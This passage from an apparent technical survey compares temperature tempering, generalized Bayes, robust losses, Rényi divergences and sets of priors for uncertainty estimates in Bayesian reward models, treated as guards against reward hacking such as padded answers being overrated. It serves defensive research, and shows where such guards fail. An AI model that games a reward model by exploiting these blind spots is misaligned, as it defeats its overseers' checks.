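The paper, which Zhang (2024) includes in the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, also proves that every tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model. For Bradley-Terry preferences, the new model gives a response with lead $\Delta$ a winning probability of $1/(1+e^{-\eta\Delta})$. Its prior is the old one multiplied, for each training comparison, by

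$$p^\eta+(1-p)^\eta,$$

where $p$ is the original winning probability. At $\eta=10$, a lead of 0.5 implies a 99.3% chance of winning instead of 62%. The extra factor is close to 1 if the model is sure of either outcome, but only $1/512$ if $p$ is one half. A developer who tempers at $T=0.1$ is in effect assuming that people have decided views on every training pair. That makes little sense for pairs that divide people, even though the result is formally Bayesian.

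### Why test scores are a poor guide to the temperature

In *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, Pitas and Arbel (2023) question whether posterior spread improves accuracy at any temperature. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets, fitted a Laplace approximation around each one, and predicted by averaging over 100 samples. The lowest temperatures almost always gave the best accuracy. As $T$ approaches zero, the approximation collapses to the single trained network, so a developer who followed this result would have no posterior variance left to guard against reward hacking.

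The best temperature also depended on the score. For log-likelihood, it was below 1, equal to 1 or above 1, depending on the dataset. Temperatures that improved calibration generally reduced accuracy, except on a dataset of clothing pictures.

Some of the loss of accuracy at higher temperatures may come from the approximation. Pitas and Arbel ran Gaussian samples of the weights through the full network, and a Gaussian fitted at the centre of a posterior can describe it poorly further out. The linearized approximation that Yang and colleagues used for reward models avoids this problem because its mean is the trained network's score at every cold temperature. But accuracy then can't be used to choose $T$, because the mean scores rank the same share of held-out comparisons correctly at $T=1$ and at $T=0.001$.

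Pitas and Arbel also dispute the view that temperature simply corrects a wrong likelihood or prior. With the temperature, prior and dataset fixed, test error varied considerably among approximations built around different networks, even though the networks were about equally accurate. The best temperature therefore depends partly on which solution training finds. Label noise and augmentation may also contribute, but we can't infer from a good temperature how much information the labels contain.

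For models whose posteriors do narrow as data accumulate, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that the temperature hardly affects predictions in large samples. The result covers likelihood tempering with $\eta$ anywhere in a fixed positive range, and it holds even if the model is wrong. To see why, suppose we estimate the mean of numbers with noise variance 1 from 1,000 observations and a flat prior. The posterior variance of the mean is $1/(1{,}000\,\eta)$, and the variance of a prediction for the next number is $1+1/(1{,}000\,\eta)$.

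| Weight of the data, $\eta$ | Standard deviation of the mean | Standard deviation of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 1.0005 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 1.00005 |

A hundredfold change in $\eta$ alters the spread of the predictions by half a percent, so it barely affects a test score. But it changes the epistemic standard deviation, which sets the size of an uncertainty penalty, by a factor of ten.

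McLatchie and colleagues find that choosing $\eta$ by cross-validation is unstable for this reason. In small samples, it often selects an extreme value that either ignores the data or discards all uncertainty about the parameters. They also note that tempering can't restore calibration lost to a wrong model, because predictions at every temperature approach those of the best wrong model.

They acknowledge that their assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks, which leaves room for the large temperature effects seen in experiments. In a reward model, the posterior can concentrate in directions that the comparisons cover well but not in the others. Held-out comparisons come mostly from the well-covered directions, where the theorem suggests the temperature will be hardest to determine.

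### When the approximation is the fault

A low temperature can also help when the model is correct but the computed posterior is not. Mean-field variational inference, for example, treats the weights as independent. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) study this method in linear regression with a Gaussian prior of equal variance in every direction. They prove that its predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one, despite the method's reputation for underestimating uncertainty.

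The quality-and-length example with $\lambda=1$ shows both errors.

| Response | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field standard deviation | Temperature that would match them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1,1) | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| Padded (0,10) | 7.07 | 0.14 | 2,500 |

A cold mean-field posterior keeps the same mean and multiplies every variance by $T$, so no single temperature is right for both honest and padded responses. At $T=0.5$, the approximation is correct for honest responses but even more overconfident about padding. At $T=2{,}500$, a penalty of one standard deviation rejects the padded response, but it also reduces every response with equal quality and length to a score of about zero, so an answer worth 5 scores about the same as an answer worth 1.

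The mismatch grows with the number of features. Suppose that 1,024 features always rise and fall together, with a data precision of 10,000 along their common direction and $\lambda=1$. For a response one unit long in that direction, the exact variance is 0.0001 and the mean-field variance is 0.093. A temperature of about 0.001 would correct it, even though nothing is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the data. In any perpendicular direction the exact variance is 1, but the cooled approximation would give 0.0001. Cooling would therefore correct the uncertainty about familiar inputs but remove nearly all the uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. This can't explain the original cold posterior experiments, which used sampling, but it could easily affect a reward model fitted with mean-field inference.

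Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in regressions on public datasets with 500 nonlinear features. The temperature that brought the approximation closest to the exact posterior was below 1 for training inputs and ordinary test inputs. It was always higher for unfamiliar inputs, and often above 1. They recommend cooling the whole posterior to correct a mean-field approximation, because this doesn't change the mean. If the likelihood or the prior is wrong, they recommend tempering only the likelihood.

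In a neural network, the mean-field approximation can get the mean wrong as well. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, studied a linear network with one hidden layer of $M$ units. Without tempering, its mean-field predictions return to the prior as the layer widens, whatever the data. They asked how fast the likelihood temperature must fall as $M$ grows to prevent this.

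| How the temperature falls with width | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| More slowly than $1/\sqrt M$ | Prior | Prior |
| Faster than $1/\sqrt M$, more slowly than $1/M$ | Least-squares fit | Prior |
| In proportion to $1/M$ | Least-squares fit | Between the prior's and zero |
| Faster than $1/M$ | Least-squares fit | Zero |

As $M$ grows, the temperature $T$ must fall faster to change the variance than to change the mean. Moving the mean away from the prior incurs a KL penalty that grows with $\sqrt M$, while the possible gain in fit doesn't depend on $M$, so $T$ must fall at least as fast as $1/\sqrt M$ before the mean can move. The variance comes from all $M$ units together, and the data constrain each unit only in proportion to $1/(MT)$, so the variance stays at its prior value until $T$ falls as fast as $1/M$.

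No schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior. In a simulated example, the exact posterior for a very wide network had a mean of 1.03 and a variance of 0.25. A temperature proportional to $1/\sqrt M$ could match the mean but left the variance at the prior's 0.5. A temperature proportional to $1/M$ could match the variance but gave a mean of 2.05, the least-squares value without any prior.

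The lower three rows of the table have the same mean, and so the same ranking of responses, but their variances range from the prior's to zero. A developer choosing by accuracy would have no reason to prefer one. Zhang and Randrianarisoa assume that the training inputs cover every direction equally, so their result concerns familiar inputs. They leave nonlinear networks and cold posteriors to later work.

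### What the two temperatures do to a guard

The linear-Gaussian model shows exactly how the two kinds of tempering change an uncertainty penalty. The curvature of the negative log posterior is $\lambda I+H$, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision and $H$ the data precision. Cooling the whole posterior divides both terms by $T$, and tempering the likelihood divides only $H$. Inverting the curvature gives the covariances:

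$$\Sigma_{\text{cold}}=T(\lambda I+H)^{-1},\qquad \Sigma_{\text{temp}}=\Big(\lambda I+\frac1T H\Big)^{-1}.$$

In a direction with prior precision $\lambda$ and data precision $h$, the variance is $T/(\lambda+h)$ under a cold posterior and $T/(T\lambda+h)$ under a likelihood-tempered one. If $h$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the two are nearly equal. If $h$ is zero, the cold posterior has variance $T/\lambda$, while the likelihood-tempered posterior has variance $1/\lambda$, the same as the original prior.

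The table applies both to the quality-and-length example at $T=0.1$, with $\lambda=1$.

| Posterior | Response | Mean score | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | honest (1,1) | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | padded (0,10) | 5.00 | 7.07 | −2.07 |
| Cold | honest (1,1) | 1.00 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| Cold | padded (0,10) | 5.00 | 2.24 | 2.76 |
| Likelihood-tempered | honest (1,1) | 1.00 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
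| Likelihood-tempered | padded (0,10) | 5.00 | 7.07 | −2.07 |

The padded response ranks above the honest one under the cold posterior but below it under the likelihood-tempered one. Both posteriors give the honest response a practically identical mean and standard deviation, so no test on familiar responses would reveal the difference between them.

A cold posterior multiplies every variance by the same number, so it only rescales the guard's penalty and can't change which responses look most uncertain. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the padded response starts to win when $T$ falls below about 0.32. A designer who knows the temperature can undo this by raising $k$, but a fixed veto threshold won't adjust by itself.

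Likelihood tempering can change the order in which the guard ranks responses by suspicion, which no choice of $k$ can do. The response $(50,50)$ lies in the direction that the data cover but is far from the training examples, and its variance before tempering is 0.50. The response $(1,0.2)$ is closer to the examples but breaks the link between quality and length, and its variance before tempering is 0.32. Likelihood tempering at $T=0.1$ reduces the first variance to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.32, so the second response now ranks as more suspicious.

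Likelihood tempering is therefore the safer of the two as a guard, but it protects only directions that the data barely constrain. If a few stray comparisons give a direction a precision of 1, its variance falls from 0.5 to 0.09 at $T=0.1$ and to 0.001 at $T=0.001$. Augmentation can also add precision to a direction without any input from annotators. In the example with lengthened copies, tempering at $T=0.1$ reduces the standard deviation of the response $(1.3,10)$ from 0.16 to 0.05, and the model then overrates it by 34 standard deviations.

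### What to tune the temperature on

*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find a temperature for prediction with little compute. The method treats $1/T$ as one more parameter and fits it together with the weights by maximum likelihood. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this took 35 minutes, followed by a single posterior run of 327 minutes, while a search over ten temperatures would have taken 3,270 minutes. A reward model would need an extra constraint, because doubling $1/T$ and halving every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Ng and colleagues also point out that researchers who want accurate predictions prefer a different temperature from those who want calibrated uncertainty under a wrong model.

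A temperature tuned for test accuracy is thus not tuned for a guard. The guard needs a temperature that makes $\sigma$ large enough for the model's errors on responses that optimization produces. New judges can measure those errors by comparing each response from an optimization run with a fixed reference response. With enough judges per pair, their votes give an estimate of the true lead. Let $e_i$ be the amount by which the model overrates the lead of response $i$, and let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of that lead at $T=1$. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the cold or warm posterior that makes $m$ such errors most probable has

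$$T=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If the errors are typically twice the reported standard deviation, $T$ should be 4. The same formula might give a $T$ below 1 for ordinary held-out responses, as it would for the honest response under the mean-field approximation.

This average treats overrating and underrating alike, but the guarantee against reward hacking requires only that the model never overrate a response by more than $k\sigma$. A cautious developer would therefore look at the largest values of $e_i/\sigma_i$ and choose $k\sqrt T$ to cover nearly all of them. Under full cooling, $k$ and $T$ matter only through this product. The kind of rank correlation between variance and error that Gleave and Irving measured would be the same at every cold temperature.

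With likelihood tempering, $k$ and $T$ have different effects, and a rank correlation between the penalty and the error on test responses can help to choose $T$. The test responses must include both familiar answers and answers with combinations of features that are missing from the training data. Their errors would show whether the penalty is larger where the error is larger. The developer would have to repeat the measurement if a stronger optimizer began to find new kinds of responses.

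## Generalized Bayes: choosing the weight of the data and the set of priors

Tempering keeps the likelihood but changes its weight. Generalized Bayes lets the designer replace the likelihood with any loss function. The loss doesn't determine how much weight the data should get relative to the prior, so the designer has to choose it.

### Updating a prior with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, start from a parameter defined by a loss instead of by a model of the data. The median of a population, for example, is the number with the smallest average distance from its members, and one can hold beliefs about it without knowing the shape of the population. Let $\ell(\theta,D)$ be the total loss of parameter value $\theta$ on the data. The updated belief should favour values with a low loss but stay close to the prior, so one looks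 for the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\theta,D)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Bissiri and colleagues also require that updating on two batches of data in turn give the same result as updating on both at once. They prove that the penalty for leaving the prior must then be the KL divergence. To find the minimum, define $q_\eta(\theta)=p(\theta)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(\theta,D)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the logarithms gives

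$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\eta)-\log Z.$$

The generalized posterior $q_\eta$ minimizes the right-hand side over $q$. If the loss is the negative log likelihood, $\eta=1$ gives Bayes' rule and any other $\eta$ gives a likelihood-tempered posterior with $T=1/\eta$.

The optimal policy in RLHF has the same form, with the original language model as the prior, the negative reward as the loss and $\eta=1/\beta$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this policy as a generalized posterior over outputs. The spread of that posterior describes how varied the policy's responses are, not how uncertain the reward is, so it can't replace $\sigma$.

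### What changes for preference data

Let $\Delta_i$ be the lead of the preferred response in comparison $i$. With the usual log loss, the generalized posterior of a reward model is

$$q_\eta(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\prod_i\big(1+e^{-\Delta_i}\big)^{-\eta}.$$

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) gives a test for whether such a distribution is a Bayesian belief. The test sums $e^{-\eta\ell}$ over all possible outcomes. If the total depends on $\theta$, no likelihood combined with this prior would produce the posterior. For one comparison with winning probability $p$, the total is $p^\eta+(1-p)^\eta$, which is the same for every $p$ only at $\eta=1$. Zhang and colleagues show that every tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of another model. The two results are consistent because that other model has a different prior.

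McAlinn and Takanashi call a posterior that fails the test a decision posterior, meaning a rule for spreading weight over parameter values. Its spread comes from the KL penalty, since minimizing expected loss alone would put all the weight on the best value. The variance $\sigma^2$ therefore reflects how strongly the designer chose to keep the result near the prior, and it is a poor guide to reliability until the designer has calibrated $\eta$.

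Using a general loss also weakens a useful check on the prior. In the quality-and-length example, where better training answers are always longer, choosing the prior precision $\lambda$ that made the ratings most probable showed that $\lambda=100$ was a mistake. With a general loss, $Z$ is no longer the probability of the data. One can still compare $Z$ for two priors under the same loss, but which prior has the higher $Z$ may depend on $\eta$.

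Generalized Bayes lets the designer choose a loss that matches the purpose. If only the ranking matters, the loss can be the number of comparisons that the model gets wrong, which requires no theory of why people disagree. But multiplying every score by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so the prior alone sets the scale of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The effect of a variance penalty or a fixed veto threshold would then depend on the prior, even for familiar responses.

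Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to choose $\eta$. One treats the prior as worth a stated number of observations. Another sets $\eta$ so that, before any data arrive, one observation and the prior have the same expected loss. For estimating a mean with squared error, this gives the same weight as a Gaussian likelihood. For a reward model with 1,000 weights and a Gaussian prior under which reward differences between responses are small, it gives $\eta=500/0.69$, or about 720. The method counts the whole prior as one observation, which is reasonable when estimating a median but would make a reward model extremely overconfident.

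### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show how badly a wrong assumption about noise can mislead ordinary Bayes. In their simplest example, they toss a fair coin to generate each data point. On heads, they draw $x$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, they set both $x$ and $y$ to exactly 0. The best prediction of $y$ is therefore 0 for every $x$, and half of the points match it exactly.

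The Bayesian model fits polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes the noise has the same variance at every $x$. The model contains the right curve, and the prior gives plenty of weight to the simple models. Yet after 100 points the average curve under the posterior swings far from zero.

The easy points at zero cause the failure. No single polynomial in the model can describe noise that is absent at $x=0$ and present elsewhere. A mixture of many complicated curves can imitate it, because the curves take the same value at zero and different values elsewhere. The mixture predicts the easy points with great confidence and gains more log score there than it loses at the other points. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, the mixture's lead over the best single model by about the 90th observation would have had a probability below $e^{-30}$, about one in ten trillion,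 if the model and prior had been right.

The posterior samples disagree where the outcomes are noisy, because disagreement is the only way the model can represent noise that varies. This is troubling for a guard against reward hacking, because the epistemic variance then reflects aleatoric noise.

In the main experiments, the inputs were independent Gaussian variables, of which only the first four affected $y$. Half of the points were again all zeros. Until about 100 observations, ordinary Bayes had roughly three times the squared error of the best model and was overconfident about its accuracy. It recovered with much more data, but more slowly when the model could use 100 inputs instead of 50. Without the all-zero points, it did very well with either number of inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen chose the example to be difficult and say that further study is needed to determine whether real data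 behave this way.

#### SafeBayes

Their remedy is to lower $\eta$, using a procedure called SafeBayes to choose it:

1. Pick a grid of values for $\eta$ from 1 downwards.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the generalized posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Draw a single parameter value from this posterior and record the log loss it would be expected to have on the next observation.
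4. Add up the losses and choose the $\eta$ with the lowest total.

The important step is scoring single posterior samples instead of their averaged prediction. Suppose half of the samples give the observed outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.69, but the average log loss of a single sample is 1.20. If every sample had given 0.5, both losses would be 0.69. Scoring single samples therefore gives no credit for good predictions that come only from averaging bad models.

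In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose $\eta\approx0.4$, and the fitted curve was close to zero. In the main experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as with correct data, as expected, since half of them contained almost no information. When the model was right, it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

Two more familiar ways of choosing $\eta$ failed. Choosing the value that made the data most probable gave an $\eta$ close to 1, and cross-validation by log score performed very badly, although cross-validation by squared error worked. Grünwald and van Ommen add that anyone who cares only about the log score should keep using ordinary Bayes.

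SafeBayes also predicted much better than ordinary Bayes in one regression where the likelihood was correct but the prior variance of the coefficients was about a thousand times too large. A smaller $\eta$ gave the prior more weight, which pulled the coefficients towards zero.

Hypercompression requires that averaging several models produce predictions that no single one can make. Bradley-Terry models meet this condition, so a reward model might suffer from it. Suppose one posterior sample gives three responses scores of 4, 0 and 0, and another gives them 4, 4 and 0. On average, the first response beats the second with probability 0.74, and the second beats the third with the same probability. Each probability corresponds to a score lead of 1.05. In a single model, the first response would then lead the third by 2.1, but the averaged probability of 0.98 corresponds to a lead of 4. A preference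 dataset with many trivially easy comparisons would resemble the data in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, though they did not test preference data. Exact SafeBayes would require a lot of computation. A grid of 25 values and 62,000 comparisons would require about 1.5 million posteriors, so a developer would have to update in large batches.

### How well the selection methods work

The normal example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, in which the model assumes the wrong variance, also shows what $\eta$ should achieve. Suppose we estimate a mean from $n$ observations with a flat prior, assuming a standard deviation of $s$ when the true one is $\tau$. The generalized posterior has variance $s^2/(n\eta)$, while the estimate really varies between datasets with variance $\tau^2/n$. The two agree when

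$$\eta=\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}.$$

If the assumed standard deviation is 1 and the true one is 2, the ratio of the assumed variance to the true variance is 0.25. At $\eta=1$, a 95% interval contains the true mean in only 67% of datasets. At $\eta=0.25$, the interval is twice as wide and contains the true mean in 95% of datasets.

In practice $\tau$ is unknown. Wu and Martin compared four ways of choosing $\eta$ from the data:

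- SafeBayes.
- A method by Holmes and Walker that matches the expected information gain to what it would be if the model were right.
- A method by Lyddon and colleagues that matches the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data.
- A method by Syring and Martin that resamples the data and adjusts $\eta$ until 95% credible sets contain the original estimate in 95% of the resamples.

In the normal example, all four methods worked when the assumed variance was slightly wrong. As the error grew, coverage fell well below 95% under SafeBayes and the Holmes-Walker method but stayed near 95% under the other two.

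The next test was a linear regression with four coefficients and noise that depended on the first input. In the mild version, the standard deviation of the noise was 0.25 for the lowest 5% of that input, 1 for the highest 5% and 0.5 in between. The severe version replaced 0.25 with 0.01 and 0.5 with 0.1. Wu and Martin simulated 1,000 datasets for each setting.

They also tested logistic regression, the most relevant case here because a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores is a logistic regression on differences between responses. The task was to estimate the improvement in a medical measurement at which a patient has a 50% chance of reporting feeling better. The true curve was a mixture of two normal distributions, and the misspecification grew as they moved further apart. This test used 500 datasets per setting. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% sets with 400 observations.

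| Model and misspecification | Syring-Martin | SafeBayes | Holmes-Walker | Lyddon et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mild | 95% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Linear, severe | 95% | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic, mild | 91% | 93% | 89% | 89% |
| Logistic, severe | 24% | 29% | 23% | 24% |

In the severe linear case, the Syring-Martin method chose an average $\eta$ of 0.53, while the method of Lyddon and colleagues chose 1.25. A single $\eta$ also rescales all well-covered directions by the same factor, whereas the sandwich covariance corrects each one separately.

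In the severe logistic case no method helped, because the posterior was centred on the wrong value. The typical error was about 0.5, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 to either side. More data made the problem worse. Under the Syring-Martin method, coverage fell from 74% with 100 observations to 24% with 400.

Changing the loss did help. Wu and Martin replaced the logistic likelihood with a loss that counts the patients on the wrong side of the threshold. With the Syring-Martin method, coverage in the severe case rose to 96%, and the intervals became nearly three times as wide. SafeBayes gave an $\eta$ close to 1 for this loss, and coverage was only 62%. A developer whose posterior is centred on the wrong answer should therefore reconsider the loss before adjusting $\eta$.

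### Warmer for coverage, colder for prediction

In these regressions, correct coverage mostly needs $\eta$ below 1, which means a warmer posterior, but neural networks often predict best with a colder one. Both findings can hold because coverage concerns the parameters, while a predictive score concerns the next observation.

A single dataset can even need both. Suppose we have 100 numbers with a true variance of 1, the dataset contains ten copies of each, and the model assumes a variance of 2. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean is $2/(1{,}000\,\eta)$, and the real variance of the estimate is $1/100$, so correct coverage needs $\eta=0.2$. The predictive variance for a new number is

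$$2+\frac{2}{1{,}000\,\eta},$$

while the average squared error of the prediction is 1.01. The prediction is too wide at every $\eta$, and each increase in $\eta$ narrows it slightly, so the log score keeps improving as $\eta$ goes to infinity. A developer who tuned on that score would remove all the epistemic variance for an improvement of about 0.001 per prediction.

Cold posteriors, which have $\eta$ above 1, can also have correct coverage. The formula $\eta=s^2/\tau^2$ gives such a value when the assumed noise level is too high, as it may be for curated labels.

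A guard relies on $\sigma$, so coverage is the more relevant target. But coverage methods aim at the best parameter value the model allows, and they resample or reweight the existing comparisons, so they can't detect a bias that the labellers share or provide evidence about directions in which the comparisons never vary.

### Choosing the weight with held-out data

Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, separate the two targets explicitly. They fit the posterior on training data and then use held-out data to form a distribution over $\eta$ and any settings of the loss. To predict single observations well, they multiply the separate predictive probabilities of the held-out observations. To cover the best parameter value, they use the joint probability

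$$p_\eta(y_1,\dots,y_J\mid D)=\int \prod_{j=1}^{J}p(y_j\mid\theta)\;q_\eta(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Here the same $\theta$ has to fit all the held-out observations. When there are many, only values of $\theta$ close to the best one fit them all, and the joint probability becomes proportional to the posterior density at the best value.

In their normal example, the two criteria can give very different values of $\eta$. Suppose the model assumes a noise variance of 2 when the true variance is 1, and the prior for the mean is a standard normal. Suppose also that 25 training observations average 1.0 when the true mean is 1.2. With unlimited held-out data, optimizing the joint criterion gives $\eta\approx2$. The posterior standard deviation is then about 0.20, which matches the distance between the training average and the true mean. Optimizing the criterion for single predictions gives an infinite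 $\eta$ and a standard deviation of zero.

This suits a guard better than matching coverage over hypothetical repetitions of the dataset, because $\eta$ responds to the error in the actual dataset. But the held-out data come from the same source as the training data. If quality also equals length in every held-out comparison, the joint probability does not depend on how the model divides the credit between the two. Lee and colleagues report better results than ordinary Bayes on simulated data and good choices of $\eta$ in a large text-analysis problem.

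### Losses that tolerate bad labels

Lee and colleagues also estimate a setting of the loss that controls how strongly surprising observations affect the posterior. The loss comes from a robust divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions that gives less weight to outliers than KL does. For a comparison in which the observed winner had probability $p$, it is

$$\ell_c=-\frac{p^{\,c-1}}{c-1}+\frac{p^{\,c}+(1-p)^{c}}{c}.$$

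As the setting $c$ approaches 1, this loss becomes the ordinary log loss, and at $c=2$ it is the squared error $(1-p)^2$, apart from a constant in each case. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that a designer who changes the loss also has to calibrate the loss's weight against the prior.

Suppose the model gives one response a lead of 6, but the label names the other as the winner. The slope of the loss with respect to that lead is 0.998 under log loss and 0.005 under squared error. With a robust loss such as squared error, a mislabelled comparison therefore has very little influence on the model when the model is confident about it.

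A robust loss is risky when the goal is to catch reward hacking. If the model strongly overrates padded answers, the few comparisons in which people reject one look like labelling mistakes, and the loss would nearly ignore them. It also doesn't correct the ranking when 60% of annotators mildly prefer one response and 40% strongly prefer the other, because the robust loss, like the standard one, is lowest when the model predicts a 60% chance that an annotator prefers the first response.

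### A different penalty for leaving the prior

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, also replace the KL divergence. Their posterior minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\theta,D)]+\mathcal{D}(q\,\|\,p)$$

over a chosen family of distributions $q$. The designer picks the loss to deal with a wrong likelihood, the divergence $\mathcal{D}$ to deal with a wrong prior, and the family to keep the computation manageable. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the usual Gaussian prior for neural networks contradicts what people know about them. It has a single peak and treats the weights as independent, but many different weight settings work equally well, and the best weights in one layer depend on those in the next.

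They recommend Rényi's divergence, a family of measures with a setting $\alpha$ that becomes the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. An example with one parameter shows its effect. The prior is standard normal, the data supply a precision of 1, and $q$ is Gaussian.

| Estimate from the data alone | Divergence | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KL | 0.50 | 0.71 |
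| 1 | Rényi, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| 10 | KL | 5.0 | 0.71 |
| 10 | Rényi, $\alpha=0.5$ | 8.5 | 3.2 |

Under KL, the posterior standard deviation is the same whether or not the data contradict the prior. Under Rényi's divergence, the prior has less influence and the posterior is wider when the data strongly contradict the prior. When the two roughly agree, the prior has slightly more influence than under KL. Knoblauch and colleagues show a similar benefit in a mixture model with 50 observations and a misspecified prior.

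This approach gives up the requirement that Bissiri and colleagues started from, that updating on two batches of data in turn must give the same result as updating on both together. Knoblauch and colleagues accept this because they think the requirement makes sense only if the prior deserves full trust and computation is unlimited.

Changing the divergence has little effect on the posterior in directions that the data never cover. Suppose the parameters split into $u$, which affects the loss, and $v$, which doesn't, and the prior makes them independent. If we keep a candidate posterior $q$'s distribution over $u$ but replace its distribution over $v$ with the prior, the expected loss stays the same. KL, Rényi and other standard divergences can't increase, because the new distribution differs from the prior only in $u$. The best posterior therefore leaves $v$ at its prior, provided the chosen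 family includes such a distribution.

In the quality-and-length example with $\lambda=100$, the fitted weight is seven prior standard deviations from zero, so Rényi's divergence widens the posterior in the covered direction. But at $\alpha=0.5$, the padded response's standard deviation rises only from 0.71 to 0.74. Its mean stays at about 4.9, and the guard still accepts it.

### Several priors at once

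A designer who doesn't trust any single prior can use a set of them, which statisticians call a credal set. Robust Bayes computes a posterior for each prior in the set and bases decisions on the resulting range. A cautious rule scores each response by its lowest posterior mean over the set. Infra-Bayesianism develops the idea for agents that act over time. Such an agent considers a set of possible distributions for its environment and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value.

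In the quality-and-length example, let the prior variances of the two weights each lie anywhere between 0.01 and 1. The honest response $(1,1)$ scores about 1 under every prior in the set. The padded response $(0,10)$ scores between 0.1 and 9.9, depending on how much credit goes to length rather than quality under the prior. Its lowest score is below the honest response's lowest score, so the rule rejects it without any variance penalty.

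The prior matters most in directions that people's comparisons don't cover. A developer could therefore also score each response under several priors and treat a wide range of scores as a warning that the comparisons did not determine the score. This warning can appear even if each posterior has a small $\sigma$. But all the posteriors share a likelihood and a dataset, so an error that comes from the labels would not widen the range.

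The rule can be too cautious. A short, excellent answer at $(2,0.5)$ has a true reward of 2, but its lowest score over the set is 0.5, so the rule ranks it below the honest response worth 1. Narrowing the set can't fix this if the set treats the two features alike. The rule rejects the padded answer only if the set includes a prior that gives quality more than 90% of the credit. By symmetry, the set then also includes a prior that gives quality less than 10%, which lowers the short answer's score below 0.65. To accept the short answer while still rejecting the padded one, the designer has to build in the belief that quality matters more than length.

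A much larger set of priors is useless. If it includes priors with every possible mean in the uncovered direction, the worst case is unboundedly bad for any response that breaks the link between quality and length, so the guard accepts only the kinds of response it has already seen. The worst-case agent that Aryal and colleagues tested also did worse because of its caution when nearly all worlds were safe.

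### The options compared

Researchers have put posteriors on reward models for other purposes too. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) fits an ordinary Laplace posterior over the roughly 512 parameters of a final layer and uses it to choose which comparisons people make. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gives the model example preferences as context and fits a Beta distribution to the probability that one response beats another.

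The last column of the table covers only the studies described in these sections.

| Option | What it corrects | Effect far from the data | Held-out information it needs | Tried on a reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling or warming the whole posterior | The overall size of $\sigma$ | Multiplies the prior variance by $T$ | New judgments of optimized responses | In effect, through Yang and colleagues' sweep of $k$ |
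| Tempering the likelihood | How much each comparison counts | Leaves the prior variance alone | Depends on how one chooses $\eta$ | Yes, by Duan and colleagues, to improve scores |
| Sandwich covariance | The spread in each covered direction | Gives no spread where data never vary | None | Approximately, through Gleave and Irving's bootstrap |
| SafeBayes | Mixtures that predict well although their members don't | Leaves the prior variance alone | None, but it processes the data in order | No |
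| Syring-Martin calibration | Coverage, if the centre is right | Leaves the prior variance alone | None, but it resamples the data | No |
| Lee and colleagues' joint criterion | Spread around the best parameter value | Leaves the prior variance alone | Comparisons kept out of training | No |
| Robust loss | The influence of bad labels | Leaves the prior variance alone | Data or judgment to set $c$ and $\eta$ | No |
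| Rényi's divergence | Conflict between the prior and the data | Leaves the prior nearly unchanged | Data or judgment to set $\alpha$ | No |
| Set of priors | Reliance on a single prior | Shows how far the score depends on the prior | None, but someone must choose the set | No |

A developer can combine several of these methods. With a Laplace posterior, for example, they could choose $\eta$ by the Syring-Martin method, which fixes the variance in directions that the comparisons cover, and then recompute the scores under a few different priors. Each new prior requires refitting the weights as well as recalculating the variances, because much of the useful information is in how the mean scores change.
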